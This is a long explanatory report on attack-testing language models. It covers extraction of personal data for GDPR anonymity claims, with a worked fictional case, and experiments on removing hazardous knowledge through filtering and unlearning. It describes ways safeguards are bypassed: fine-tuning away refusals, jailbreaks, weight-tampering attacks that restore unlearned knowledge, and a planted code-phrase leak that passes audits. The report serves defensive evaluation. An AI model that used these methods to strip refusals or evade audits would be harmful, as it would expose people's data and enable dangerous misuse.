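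Suppose an attacker has a list of 10,000 people, of whom 1,000 were in the supplier's fine-tuning set for customers in arrears. One attack flags 60% of these customers and 10% of everyone else. It produces 600 correct flags and 900 wrong ones, so most of its flags are wrong. Another attack flags 4% of the customers in arrears and 0.1% of everyone else. It produces 40 correct flags and 9 wrong ones, so about four in five are correct. The second attack finds far fewer customers, but its results are accurate enough that a landlord could act on them.

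Even this rate is an average over all training records, so the risk to an individual person can be much higher. Aerni and colleagues, cited by Brännvall and colleagues, measured an attack that identified 4% of a dataset's records at a false positive rate of 0.1%. At the same false positive rate, it identified the most exposed record 99.9% of the time.

The supplier should therefore report results for the most exposed customers separately, although finding them is difficult. Different attacks, and even repeated runs of the same attack, can flag largely different people. The most exposed group also changes with the data. In one experiment, when researchers removed the most exposed tenth of the records and trained new models on the rest, some previously safe records became exposed, probably because they were now the unusual ones. If the supplier deletes Orlik's letters and retrains the model,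 it can't assume the earlier test results still hold for everyone else.

To estimate the risk to a single customer, the supplier can repeat the training many times and attack each resulting model. If 300 models trained with Orlik's letters all resist the attack, the 3/N rule gives a risk from that attack of at most about 1% for a model produced in the same way. This result describes the training process, so the tester still has to attack the model that the supplier intends to release.

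All of this has to happen before the supplier deletes the letters. Brännvall and colleagues describe a company that tests its model, finds no significant leakage on average, and releases it. One person then withdraws consent and asks for erasure. The earlier test provides very little information about that person, and without the training data the company can no longer compare models trained with and without that person's record.

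### Audits that miss recoverable text

More attempts and better statistics do not help if the tester measures the wrong thing. Many common audits measure the probability a model assigns to a training record, assuming that a memorised record will have an unusually high one. Che and colleagues ran a set of these audits on models with planted leaks. One model passed the audits even though a code phrase made it reproduce the planted text word for word, and no single audit caught every leak.

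The energy supplier has no reason to plant such a leak in its own model. But an authority that examines somebody else's model, or a supplier that buys one, can't always rule it out. When they can't, the tester should ask for evidence about the model's training as well as access to the model.

A model can also pass a narrow test without its developer trying to hide anything. In Li and colleagues' experiments with the Enron emails, ordinary prompts failed to extract addresses that the models gave after further fine-tuning. In both cases, the test correctly showed that one attack failed, but a different attack worked. A tester should therefore try several ways of obtaining the text itself.

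### Forecasting rare disclosures

The 3/N rule counts each attempt only as a success or a failure, but a tester can learn more by measuring how close each failed attempt came to succeeding. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used such measurements in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict failures too rare to appear in a small test.

Researchers, most of them at Anthropic, wanted to know whether a model that seems safe when tested on hundreds of prompts will still behave safely when users send many thousands. For each prompt, they measured the probability that the model produces a specific unwanted output. Nearly all of these probabilities are tiny, but a few are much larger, and the largest one in a sample tends to grow in a regular way as the sample gets bigger.

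A supplier can forecast a serious leak without ever seeing Orlik's address in an answer. Suppose it tries many prompts and calculates how likely each one is to produce the address. The best prompt in a hundred has a probability of 10^−6, and the best in a thousand has 10^−4, so the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in prompts, the best prompt in 10,000 will have an exponent of about 2.7, or a probability of 0.2%, and the best in 100,000 will have a probability of about 1.7%.

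Jones and colleagues fit this relationship to the ten highest probabilities in the sample. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and assume that the highest scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. Extreme value theory gives some reason to expect this linear relationship but does not guarantee it.

The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 prompts for each substance, made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000, and compared these with the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Of the forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% were. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on the whole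 sample.

The supplier could apply this method quite easily, since it knows Orlik's address and can calculate the probability of that exact text. But the forecasts are rough. If a forecast of 1% is correct to within a factor of ten, the true value may be from 0.1% to 10%, which could put it on either side of the supplier's threshold. The method also assumes that attackers draw their prompts from the same source as the tester. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt after failed attempts, and they checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude.

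*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate how often a model gives rare harmful answers. The method changes the model so that these answers become more common, samples from the changed model, and then corrects for the change. With 500 samples, it can estimate probabilities of around 0.01%, whereas 500 failed attempts on the unchanged model would only rule out rates above 0.6%. The method estimates the risk for one prompt at a time, so the tester still has to choose the right prompts.

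*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that also searches for the prompts. It starts with random prompts, keeps those with the worst results, and generates variations that are at least as bad, repeating these steps until it reaches the behaviour of interest. If each round keeps the worst tenth, three rounds lead to behaviour that about one in a thousand of the original prompts would produce. The method needs as few as 200 evaluations and no access to the weights.

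Eshra and colleagues measured excessively long and repetitive answers, and answers can be more or less long and repetitive. Extraction may be harder to approach step by step, because an answer with half of Orlik's customer number right might be no closer to the full number than any other answer. The study's probabilities also apply to artificial prompts, and the researchers warn against interpreting them as rates in real use.

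To test for accidental disclosure, the tester needs realistic prompts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI tests a new model on a sample of real user traffic. When the rate of a misbehaviour later changed by at least half, the simulation had predicted the direction 92% of the time. The supplier could similarly test its model on the prompts its clerks sent to an earlier one. But the paper notes that such simulations are less precise when events are very rare. To rule out a disclosure rate of one in 100,000 letters, the supplier would need about 300,000 simulated letters without a disclosure.

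### Attacks that nobody has invented yet

All these methods start from attacks a tester can run today. Paragraph 29(e) of the EDPB's draft guidelines also requires the assessor to consider reasonably foreseeable technological developments. A supplier that runs a query service can respond to these developments as they arise, but a developer who publishes the weights has to allow for them before release.

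The length of access affects how far ahead the assessor has to look. Brännvall and colleagues suggest that if people can use data only inside a secure environment and their access ends on a fixed date, the assessor need only consider developments expected before that date. This limit doesn't cover outputs they have taken away or facts they remember, and it doesn't apply to published weights, because access to those has no end date.

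A developer can add a safety margin by testing against a stronger attacker than it expects. In the most extreme version, the attacker knows all the training data except Orlik's record. If the best possible attack with these advantages fails, every attacker with fewer advantages will fail too.

This margin covers foreseeable changes. Orlik's former partner may learn her customer number from a data breach, but the tested attacker already had it. The tested attacker's larger budget also allows for cheaper computing. If the cost of a query halves every year, testing with ten times the budget the supplier expects an attacker to have today covers a little over three years. For weights that people may still be using in ten years, the supplier would need to test with about a thousand times that expected budget.

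The margin may not cover a better method. Inferring that a weaker attacker would fail because a stronger one did is valid only if the tester ran something close to the best attack available to the stronger one. For membership inference, the best attack is known in theory once the attacker's knowledge is fixed, although testers can only approximate it for real models. That benchmark does not cover extraction. Brännvall and colleagues point out that researchers have in some cases reconstructed a significant part of the training data from a classifier's parameters, which a membership test would not have revealed.

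The 2023 attack on ChatGPT shows that a larger testing budget can do little to reveal what a new method would extract. Before the attack was known, a tester who sent many more ordinary prompts might still have missed most of the passages that Nasr and colleagues extracted.

It isn't clear whether the law requires a developer to allow for such surprises. In one place, the EDPB describes its simplified approach as a test of whether re-identification is "even possible in theory", which could include attacks that nobody has invented. Brännvall and colleagues leave the legal question open, but they think a narrower interpretation fits the text better. Under that interpretation, the simplified approach assumes that somebody can use every reasonably likely method that exists, while future methods count only if they are reasonably foreseeable.

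The narrower interpretation seems more workable, since no attack test could satisfy the broader one. But even under the narrower one, if an unforeseeable attack later makes the data personal again, the EDPB holds the developer accountable for any further processing of that data.

Only formal evidence covers attacks that nobody has foreseen, and only if its limit is low enough for the facts in question. If the supplier can't train a useful model with a strong enough guarantee, it has good reason to keep the weights on its own servers, where it can still respond to a new attack.

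## A complete evaluation worked through for one model

Brackwater, a fictional broadband company, holds support records on 200,000 customers, each with a random eight-digit account number. One customer, Jana Orlik, has the number 58203174. Brackwater fine-tunes a general language model on about 600,000 messages from these records so that the model can draft replies to complaints. The company wants to sell ten smaller broadband firms access to the model and, a year later, publish its weights.

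For each release, Brackwater has to show that there is only an insignificant likelihood of anyone obtaining personal data about any of the 200,000 customers by means reasonably likely to be used. A sensible company would remove the account numbers before training, but this example includes them because they make extraction easy to recognize. A random eight-digit number is very hard to guess, so a correct answer almost certainly comes from the customer's own data.

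### The values Brackwater has to fix

The last column of the table separates what the law and the EDPB's guidance provide from what Brackwater chooses.

| Element | Query service | Weights release | Rule or choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant entities | Brackwater; 500 support staff at the ten client firms | Anyone | Rule: everyone with a realistic prospect of access. Choice: treating theft of the weights as unrealistic for the service |
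| Access | Prompts and final answers, no fine-tuning | Full copy, including fine-tuning | Follows from the release |
| Side information | The target's name, address and complaint | The target's whole record except the account number | Rule: obtainable information counts. Choice: how much to assume |
| Query budget | $100 per target, or 50,000 queries; for accidents, 3.3 million answers a year | $200,000 of computing for all targets together | Rule: cost and time count. Choice: every figure |
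| Success event | The right number for a named customer, within ten guesses | The same | Rule: a specific and meaningful inference. Choice: the number of guesses |
| Threshold | 0.1% | 0.1% | Rule: "insignificant". Choice: 0.1% |
| Canaries | 2,995, plus 50 controls | The same ones | Choice |
| Decision rule | No canaries and no real customers recovered, at 95% confidence | The same | Choice |
| Reassessment | Every year, and after a new attack, an incident or a change to the service | After a new attack, though Brackwater can't recall the weights | Recommended by the EDPB. Choice: the dates and triggers |

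The attacker gets ten guesses because Brackwater's phone line blocks callers after ten wrong account numbers. Without the model, ten guesses would have a one in ten million chance of finding Orlik's number.

The success event requires both the right name and the right number. With 200,000 customers and 100 million possible numbers, an invented number has a 1 in 500 chance of belonging to a real customer. A tester who counted every number on the customer list as a leak would therefore find leaks even in a model that had never seen the list.

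The $100 is again a tracing agency's fee. The larger budget is based on a data broker's price of ten cents per number, or $20,000 for all of them, with a tenfold margin to allow for cheaper computing in later years.

For accidental disclosure, Brackwater expects 500 staff to generate 30 answers each per day, 220 working days a year. It simulates ten million routine answers, which would cost about $20,000 at a fifth of a cent each. If none of them discloses a customer's number, Brackwater can be 95% confident that the expected number of disclosures in a year of similar use is at most about one.

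The records contain more than account numbers, so Brackwater also tests whether the model reveals addresses or the content of complaints. It compares the results with those for another 5,000 customers whose records it set aside before training.

### How the threshold sets the number of canaries

Brackwater invents 2,995 customers, gives each a random account number and adds messages about them to the training data. If the attack recovers none of these canaries, the number of canaries alone determines the highest share of such records that the attack could still expose. The table shows how many canaries Brackwater needs at 95% confidence, which is a statistical convention, not a legal rule.

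| Threshold | Canaries needed, with none recovered | Customers who could still be exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 32 | 18,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 2,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 200 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 20 |
| 1 in 200,000 | About 600,000 | 1 |

The first row uses the health regulators' figure of 0.09. A company that adopted it could plant 32 canaries, recover none and report a pass, although the attack might work on 18,000 of its customers. The last row would require three times as many invented customers as real ones.

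Stricter thresholds also change the model, because they require more canaries in the training set. Brackwater has removed repeated messages so that no real account number appears more than four times, and it puts each canary in four messages to match the most exposed customers. The 2,995 canaries then take up 11,980 messages, about 2% of the training set. At a threshold of 0.01%, canaries would make up about a sixth of the training set.

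The calculation assumes the canaries are independent. If Brackwater wrote all of them from one template, the model might retain all or none, and 2,995 canaries would provide little more evidence than one. Their names, wording and complaints therefore have to vary as much as those of real customers.

The 50 controls are canaries that appear in 100 messages each, so a working attack should recover most of them. Brackwater also chooses a threshold in advance and will treat the test as invalid if the attack recovers fewer than 40.

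With 2,995 canaries, a single recovery raises the upper limit above 0.1%. A model that exposes 0.05% of such records, half the permitted share, would therefore miss a clean pass 78% of the time. Brännvall and colleagues describe how the Basel rules for banks' risk models handle a similar problem with a middle zone between passing and failing, in which the supervisor should ask the bank for more information. Brackwater uses a middle zone too, when the attack recovers one or two canaries and no real customer's number. It then retrains with more canaries, tests again, and reports both rounds. About 4,700 canaries would be enough to meet the 0.1% threshold with one recovery. Three or more recoveries out of 2,995 are a failure.

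Brackwater has to add all canaries to the training data before training begins. Since both releases use the same model, it has to plan for the weights release before it launches the service.

### What canaries cannot show about real customers

Even with a perfect result, 200 customers could be exposed, and the law protects each of them. Brackwater also has to assume that real records behave like invented ones, as Brännvall and colleagues point out.

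A real record can stand out in ways that the canaries do not copy. CNIL gives the example of a neural network trained on households' electricity use to recognise their appliances. If only a few homes own a certain appliance, the network may be much more confident about those homes, which reveals that they were in the training data. At Brackwater, the unusual record might come from a customer who writes in verse, or one whose complaint also appears on a public forum that the original model was trained on. Canaries with account numbers also do not show whether someone could extract a customer's illness, mentioned once in a request for an urgent repair.

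Brackwater should therefore run the same attack on all 200,000 real customers while it still has their records. The customers' numbers are random too, so a correct answer is just as conclusive. Because Brackwater has the weights, it can search for the ten most probable numbers after each name instead of sending 50,000 queries per person.

The canaries are still useful because they are nobody's personal data. An outside tester can work with them without seeing customer records. Brackwater can also keep the list of canaries after deleting those records and use it to repeat the test when somebody publishes a new attack.

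### The verdict on each release

Suppose the query service passes. The attack recovers 47 of the 50 controls, none of the 2,995 canaries and none of the real numbers. The ten million routine answers disclose nothing. The model guesses addresses and complaints no better for customers in the training data than for customers whose records Brackwater set aside.

A year later, the tester prepares for the release of the model's weights. CNIL recommends starting with easy attacks and moving on to harder ones. Ordinary prompts again recover nothing. The tester then fine-tunes the model on a hundred pairs of names and account numbers, as an attacker with some leaked bills could do, and asks it for other customers' numbers. This costs less than $500 and recovers 7 canaries and 212 real customers' numbers. Guessing would find 0.02 real customers' numbers on average.

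The weights fail the evaluation, so Brackwater can't publish them as anonymous. The 212 customers alone would be enough for this result. Based on seven canaries, the exposed share of similar records is about 0.23%, and possibly as high as 0.44%.

Like the hospital in CNIL's example, Brackwater can now stop testing and assume that the complaints are just as easy to extract, or keep testing to find out. To get an anonymous model, it would have to replace the account numbers with placeholders, retrain the model and test the new one from the beginning.

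The result also affects the service, which runs on the same weights. Brackwater has those weights and could carry out the attack itself, so the model is personal data for Brackwater. The clients may be in a different position, because CNIL accepts that using a system can fall outside the GDPR even if the model inside it is not anonymous. For this to apply, the system's safeguards must make extraction unlikely enough, and users must have no realistic way of getting the model itself.

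Brackwater's evidence supports that claim for the ten clients, but only against the attacks it tried and only while the weights are secure. The decision to leave out thieves now matters a great deal, though it looked minor in the first evaluation. Brackwater would have known this a year earlier if it had tested the weights before launching the service.

### What the authorities would want on file

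CNIL's method starts with warning signs that a model may have memorised personal data. Brackwater's model shows several: the training data contains names and addresses, the company fine-tuned on that data without differential privacy, and the model generates text. CNIL would therefore expect attack tests. According to CNIL, even a model with no warning signs may still need testing. CNIL always requires test results for a system built on a model that is not anonymous.

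The one obvious gap in the evaluation is that Brackwater did not try membership inference, which CNIL and the EDPB both list among the attacks a test may cover. The company could argue that being one of its customers reveals very little, but it would have to put that argument in writing.

Paragraph 58 of the EDPB's 2024 opinion lists what an authority should ideally find in the documentation. Brackwater's evaluation provides only part of it.

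| Paragraph 58 | What the evaluation provides |
|---|---|
| (a) The data protection impact assessment (a risk analysis that the GDPR requires for high-risk processing), or the reasons for not making one | Nothing |
| (b) Advice from the data protection officer, if the company has or should have one | Nothing |
| (c) Measures taken when designing the model, for each source of data, with the threat model and risk assessments behind them | The threat model and the removal of repeated messages |
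| (d) Measures at every stage that kept personal data out of the model or checked for it | The checks |
| (e) Theoretical resistance to attacks, and reports of who tested the model, when, how and how thoroughly, with the results | The reports and results, but no theoretical analysis |
| (f) Information for the firms that deploy the model and the people in the data, including remaining risks | Nothing |

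CNIL asks for much the same documents. It also wants the attack scenarios to range from the weakest attackers to the strongest. It recommends giving a system's users enough documentation to check a claim that their use falls outside the GDPR. Brackwater's ten clients could then see how much that claim depends on the security of the weights.

Findata, the Finnish authority for the secondary use of health and social data, has a more practical procedure. According to Brännvall and colleagues, researchers who want to take a trained model out of a secure environment must fill in a form with 28 questions. These cover the model, its training data, performance and intended use, any privacy techniques, and anonymity. Only one is about whether anyone has tested the model's resistance to attacks. Findata then makes its own risk-based assessment. Brackwater does not need Findata's permission, but the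 form shows that an authority can decide with attack tests as a small part of the evidence.

Brännvall and colleagues note that neither the EDPB's opinion nor its draft guidelines specify what a test report must contain for an authority to judge the results. They suggest including what the test could have detected, the results for the most exposed people, and every earlier round of testing. Brackwater would therefore report the controls and the 212 customers even if a retrained model later passes, which is more than the EDPB documents require.

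### PANAME, a library for running the tests

Brackwater would not have to program all the attacks itself. CNIL's *PANAME* (2025) announced an 18-month project to build a shared software library for testing the privacy of AI models. CNIL leads the project and provides the legal framework. PEReN, a French government unit for digital regulation, is mainly responsible for writing the software. The cybersecurity agency ANSSI contributes its knowledge of attacks, and a research project led by the computer science institute Inria provides the scientific direction.

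Researchers have published many attacks, but mostly as experimental code that companies can't use without a lot more work, and there was no standard way to program the tests. The partners wanted to solve this. In CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt (AMI)* (2026), they looked for organisations to try the library between April and June 2026.

CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI released the first version of the PANAME library on 7 December 2026, as Lausson (2026) reports in *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA*. About thirty companies had tested it, according to Data Governance Signal's *CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI release PANAME, an open-source library*. The library covers five steps: connecting to the model, setting up the data, running the attacks, calculating the risk and writing a report. Its attacks include membership inference, attribute inference and reconstruction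 of training data, with or without access to the model's internals.

Brackwater could use it for both releases. It connects to query services that follow OpenAI's format and to models stored as GGUF files, a common format for running language models on one's own computer. It also supports one type of classifier. The partners warn that a negative result can't rule out a leak. They plan a scientific challenge and, in early 2027, a workshop.

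A standard library makes tests cheaper and easier to compare, but Brackwater would still have to choose and defend the values in its table.

Running the library can count as processing personal data, since a successful attack produces some. In its call for testers, CNIL treated the trial's processing as scientific research. Each participant was responsible for its own tests and had to identify a legal basis, work in a secure environment and make no decisions about individuals from the results. For tests outside such a trial, Brännvall and colleagues read the draft guidelines as making a test before release part of the anonymisation. On that reading, the test can share the legal basis of the earlier processing if it serves the same purposes.

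### What the result is worth in law

Brackwater's own verdict does not bind any authority. Article 5(2) of the GDPR requires the controller to be able to demonstrate that it complies. According to the EDPB, an authority may conclude that Brackwater has breached this duty if it can't confirm, from the documentation and its other checks, that the company took effective measures to anonymise the model. Brackwater could therefore be found in breach because it kept poor records, even if the model leaks nothing.

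Good records also help the provider if an unforeseeable new attack later extracts customers' data from a retrained model that passed the evaluation. CNIL says the provider may not be liable if its analysis was sufficient and well documented and it responds properly to the breach. CNIL also recommends checking regularly that the analysis still holds and giving users a way to report incidents.

The law does not require an outside tester, but the EDPB wants the documentation to state who ran the tests. Brännvall and colleagues recommend using a tester who is sufficiently independent of the people who built the model and of those who decide on its release, as banks do when they validate their risk models. They cite Buscemi and colleagues, who see a clear conflict of interest when a company chooses its own tests, because it can make a model look good by leaving out some tests. In Brackwater's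 case, a manager who wanted to publish the weights could have ended the evaluation after the ordinary prompts, but a tester who had committed to the list of attacks in advance would have had to continue.

Brackwater might also agree the tests with an authority through a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which authorities supervise the development of new AI systems. EU countries must have at least one for AI by 2 August 2027. The rules adopted in November 2026 do not require a sandbox plan to include test methods or thresholds, but Brännvall and colleagues think a plan could include them. The authority's final report could then record Brackwater's tests and their results, although the report would not count as a declaration of conformity.

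Certification under Article 42 of the GDPR would not settle the matter either, because it shows that *processing operations* by controllers and processors comply with the regulation. Collecting support messages, fine-tuning a model on them and running it for clients can all be processing operations, but a file of weights is not one. If the weights were anonymous, the GDPR would not apply to them, so there would be no compliance to certify. If they are personal data, a certificate could show that Brackwater handles them lawfully, but not that nobody can extract Orlik's account number.

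A certificate for the way Brackwater trains and tests its models could still support its case. But it would last at most three years before renewal, and under Article 42(4) it would not reduce the company's responsibility or the authority's powers.

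## Experiments on removing hazardous knowledge from models

Brackwater had to show that nobody could realistically get its customers' data out of its model. Some AI developers similarly claim that a model does not hold, or cannot supply, information that would help somebody build a biological weapon or attack a computer network. Researchers test both kinds of claim in much the same way, by attacking the model.

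### Filtering, unlearning and refusal

Developers have three main ways to keep a model from supplying dangerous information. They can filter the training data by removing documents on dangerous topics before pre-training. They can try unlearning, which means training a finished model further so that it loses its knowledge of those topics and keeps everything else. Or they can train the model to refuse dangerous requests.

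Only filtering and unlearning aim to leave a model without the hazardous knowledge. A model that refuses still has it, just as a chat model can hold training text that it does not recite to ordinary users. An attacker who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss to comply with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, note that refusals also fail against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around them. A jailbreak cannot extract knowledge that is not in the weights.

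Most leading developers filter their data to some extent. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviewed what these companies had published and found that none gave precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked that the filtering worked. Most of the public evidence therefore comes from researchers who built or modified models themselves.

### The WMDP benchmark

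Researchers need questions about dangerous knowledge to test whether a model has lost it, but publishing those questions could help an attacker. To limit this risk, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, wrote questions on knowledge that comes before, or lies close to, what an attacker would need, and experts removed any they considered sensitive. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) consists of four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and cost over $200,000 to develop. Li, Pan and colleagues count 4,157 questions, while *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) gives 3,668: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

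To check whether the public questions were a good stand-in, the researchers also tested two models on 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive. The models scored about as well on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning.

They also introduced an unlearning method. It reduced the biology score of Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, from 65.5% to 29.3%. Guessing would give 25%. The model's score on a general knowledge exam fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but its score on the virology part of that exam fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, so the method had also removed ordinary knowledge that a medical student might want.

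Li, Pan and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with an attack. But they also warn that multiple-choice questions can miss dangers that appear only in longer tasks, that the benchmark stays fixed as threats change, and that relying on it alone could create a false sense of safety.

Test results also depend on how questions are asked, since a model that fails a question in one form may answer it correctly in another. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested two unlearning methods and found that simple rephrasing, or showing the model five example questions first, could raise accuracy on unlearning benchmarks more than tenfold.

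A low score can also mean that unlearning has broken the model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a version of Zephyr-7B whose score on general questions had fallen to 26%. Further training raised that score to 55% and the score on the unlearned topics by 17 percentage points. The paper attributes part of the second gain to repairing a collapsed model rather than recovering the targeted knowledge.

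High scores can mislead as well, because some questions are easy to guess. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right, well above the 25% expected from picking at random among four options. To correct for this, they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868 questions. They also made a 1,076-question version in which the model never sees the options together and the tester measures the probability the model assigns to each answer.

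### Knowledge that returns after unlearning

Researchers test unlearning by training the model a little more and checking whether the knowledge comes back. It usually does, although the newest methods may be better at preventing this. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares an established unlearning method with a new one on Zephyr-7B. After unlearning with the established method, the model answered 26% of biology questions correctly. Three passes through a set of retraining examples raised this to 51%, and in a test with 60 examples it reached 63%. With the new method, accuracy was still 26% after three passes.

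That null result is promising, but the attack was small. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known methods against a larger one. Llama-3-8B-Instruct originally answered 51% of 255 test questions correctly. The researchers applied each method to the model, then retrained it on 1,020 other biology questions from WMDP. With enough tuning of the attack, no method prevented the model from relearning.

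Good results before retraining don't predict good results after it. In the tests described in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, the methods that looked best before retraining had the largest score increases afterwards. Two versions of Zephyr-7B that had scored close to chance gained 27 and 28 percentage points. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore compares models that start from nearly the same score. Adding its technique to existing methods lowered scores after retraining, so the improvement was not just due to a different starting point.

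If an attacker trains a model on dangerous facts and it then knows them, the model may have still had that knowledge before the training, or it may have just learned it. Deeb and Roger designed an experiment to distinguish these cases. They collected sets of facts that reveal almost nothing about each other, such as the years of unrelated historical events. They applied unlearning to all the facts in a set, retrained the model on 628 of them, and tested it on the other 157. Learning the date of one event does not teach a model the date of another, so any improvement on the 157 must come from knowledge the model still had.

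For every unlearning method that Deeb and Roger tested, retraining brought the unlearned model to at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. This result applies to facts learned in pre-training and to versions of the methods that did little damage to other knowledge. They conclude that the methods hid most of the information without removing it.

The 88% somewhat overstates the recovery, because a model can score above zero by guessing. If the original model scores 70% on questions with four options, an unlearned model that recovers 88% of that score gets about 62%. A model that recovers nothing would still get 25% by guessing, so the attacker has regained about 81% of the original model's advantage over guessing.

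Deeb and Roger also define what real removal would require. Suppose a model knows that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning has removed this fact, the weights should reveal nothing about whether the answer was 1948 or 1949. In symbols,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Y is the answer, θ is the model's weights before unlearning, and U(θ) is its weights afterwards. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition works only for facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge. Its reasoning is similar to the EDPB's comparison between models trained with and without one person's data. The retraining experiment can only estimate whether the condition holds.

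The researchers also taught a model invented birthdays by fine-tuning and then tried to make it unlearn them. Their results suggest that unlearning looks more robust on such facts than on knowledge from pre-training. A developer who tests an unlearning method only on facts added late in training could therefore overestimate how well it works.

### Attacks through the prompt and attacks on the weights

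In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured how much the attacker's access to the model matters. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which answered 70% of the WMDP biology questions correctly before unlearning. They then ran five attacks that use only prompts and six that change the model's weights or internal activity.

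The best version from each of the eight unlearning methods scored between 24% and 32% before any attack. The most effective prompt attack on each raised the scores only to between 27% and 39%. The most effective tampering attack raised seven of the eight scores to between 57% and 71%. An attacker could undo leading methods within 16 steps of fine-tuning, where each step adjusts the weights once after the model processes a small batch of text.

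The eighth method held the score down to 36%, but it made the model hard to use for anything, not just for biology. The model scored 0.12 on a test of conversation, compared with 0.78 for the original, and it often struggled to write fluently.

A developer that tested only prompts would have judged most of these models safe. The first results on WMDP were similar. Li, Pan and colleagues ran an automated prompt attack on an unlearned model for more than seven hours and got only gibberish, although the same attack had broken the original model in under 50 steps. But they tried it on only one question from each of two subjects. They also reported that fine-tuning restored the knowledge in a model with public weights, and they recommended their method for query services instead.

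Tampering can be a useful test even for a service that never releases its weights. Che, Casper and colleagues found that fine-tuning attacks recovered more knowledge than the best prompt attacks they tried. A tester can therefore use fine-tuning as a conservative estimate of what prompt attacks, including unfamiliar ones, might achieve, though this relationship is not guaranteed to hold for every future attack.

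Doshi and Stickland found that training on unrelated data could almost completely restore an unlearned model's earlier performance. A customer that trains such a model on its own documents might therefore bring back the dangerous knowledge without intending to or noticing.

### Filtering and suppression during pre-training

Because unlearning leaves so much knowledge in the weights, researchers have turned to pre-training. In *DETER*, the newest experiment, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of a training set. At regular intervals during pre-training, they also adjusted the model to make the text of some of those documents less probable. They chose medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge because small models can learn enough of it to measure.

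They then fine-tuned each finished model on medical papers until it predicted them as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. The table shows how many million tokens of text this took. Token filtering removes individual medical words and passages instead of whole documents.

| Model size (parameters) | Document filtering | Filtering, then unlearning | Token filtering | Filtering with suppression |
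|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

The largest model was about 20 times as hard to retrain after suppression as after document filtering, and suppression's advantage grew with model size. But every model eventually caught up with the unfiltered one. Even the 2.09 million tokens were only 0.01% of the text used in pre-training. Glarou and Jaggi note that their results do not show whether the method would work for genuinely dangerous knowledge or in much larger models.

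Token filtering had already looked promising in slightly larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, also using medicine as a substitute for hazardous knowledge. Their largest model with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

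When the largest models were fine-tuned on medical text, an unlearned model needed one-thirteenth as many tokens to recover as a model trained with token filtering. The unlearned model had scored worse on medicine before fine-tuning, so its initial score was again a poor predictor of how long the effect of unlearning would last.

Filtering and refusal training can work together, but this depends on how the developer filters. Rathi and Radford trained filtered models to refuse medical questions, to test the reasonable objection that a model may need to know about a dangerous topic to recognise and refuse questions about it. The model whose training text had the medical tokens removed learned to refuse these questions at twice the rate of the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more other questions. The model trained with document filtering did much worse and also refused many ordinary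 requests.

### Deep Ignorance

Unlike these 2026 filtering experiments, O'Brien and colleagues used text about biological threats, and their models were several times larger. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, filtering the data for some models and not for others.

Their filter first searched each document for terms associated with dangerous biology and flagged those that contained enough of them. In one version, the researchers removed every flagged document, which amounted to 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. In another version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage and let harmless ones through, which reduced the share removed there to about 5%. This combined filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The filtered models did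 about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general ability.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after training. The filtered models also still lacked the hazardous knowledge after fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text, which quickly undid the safeguards added after training.

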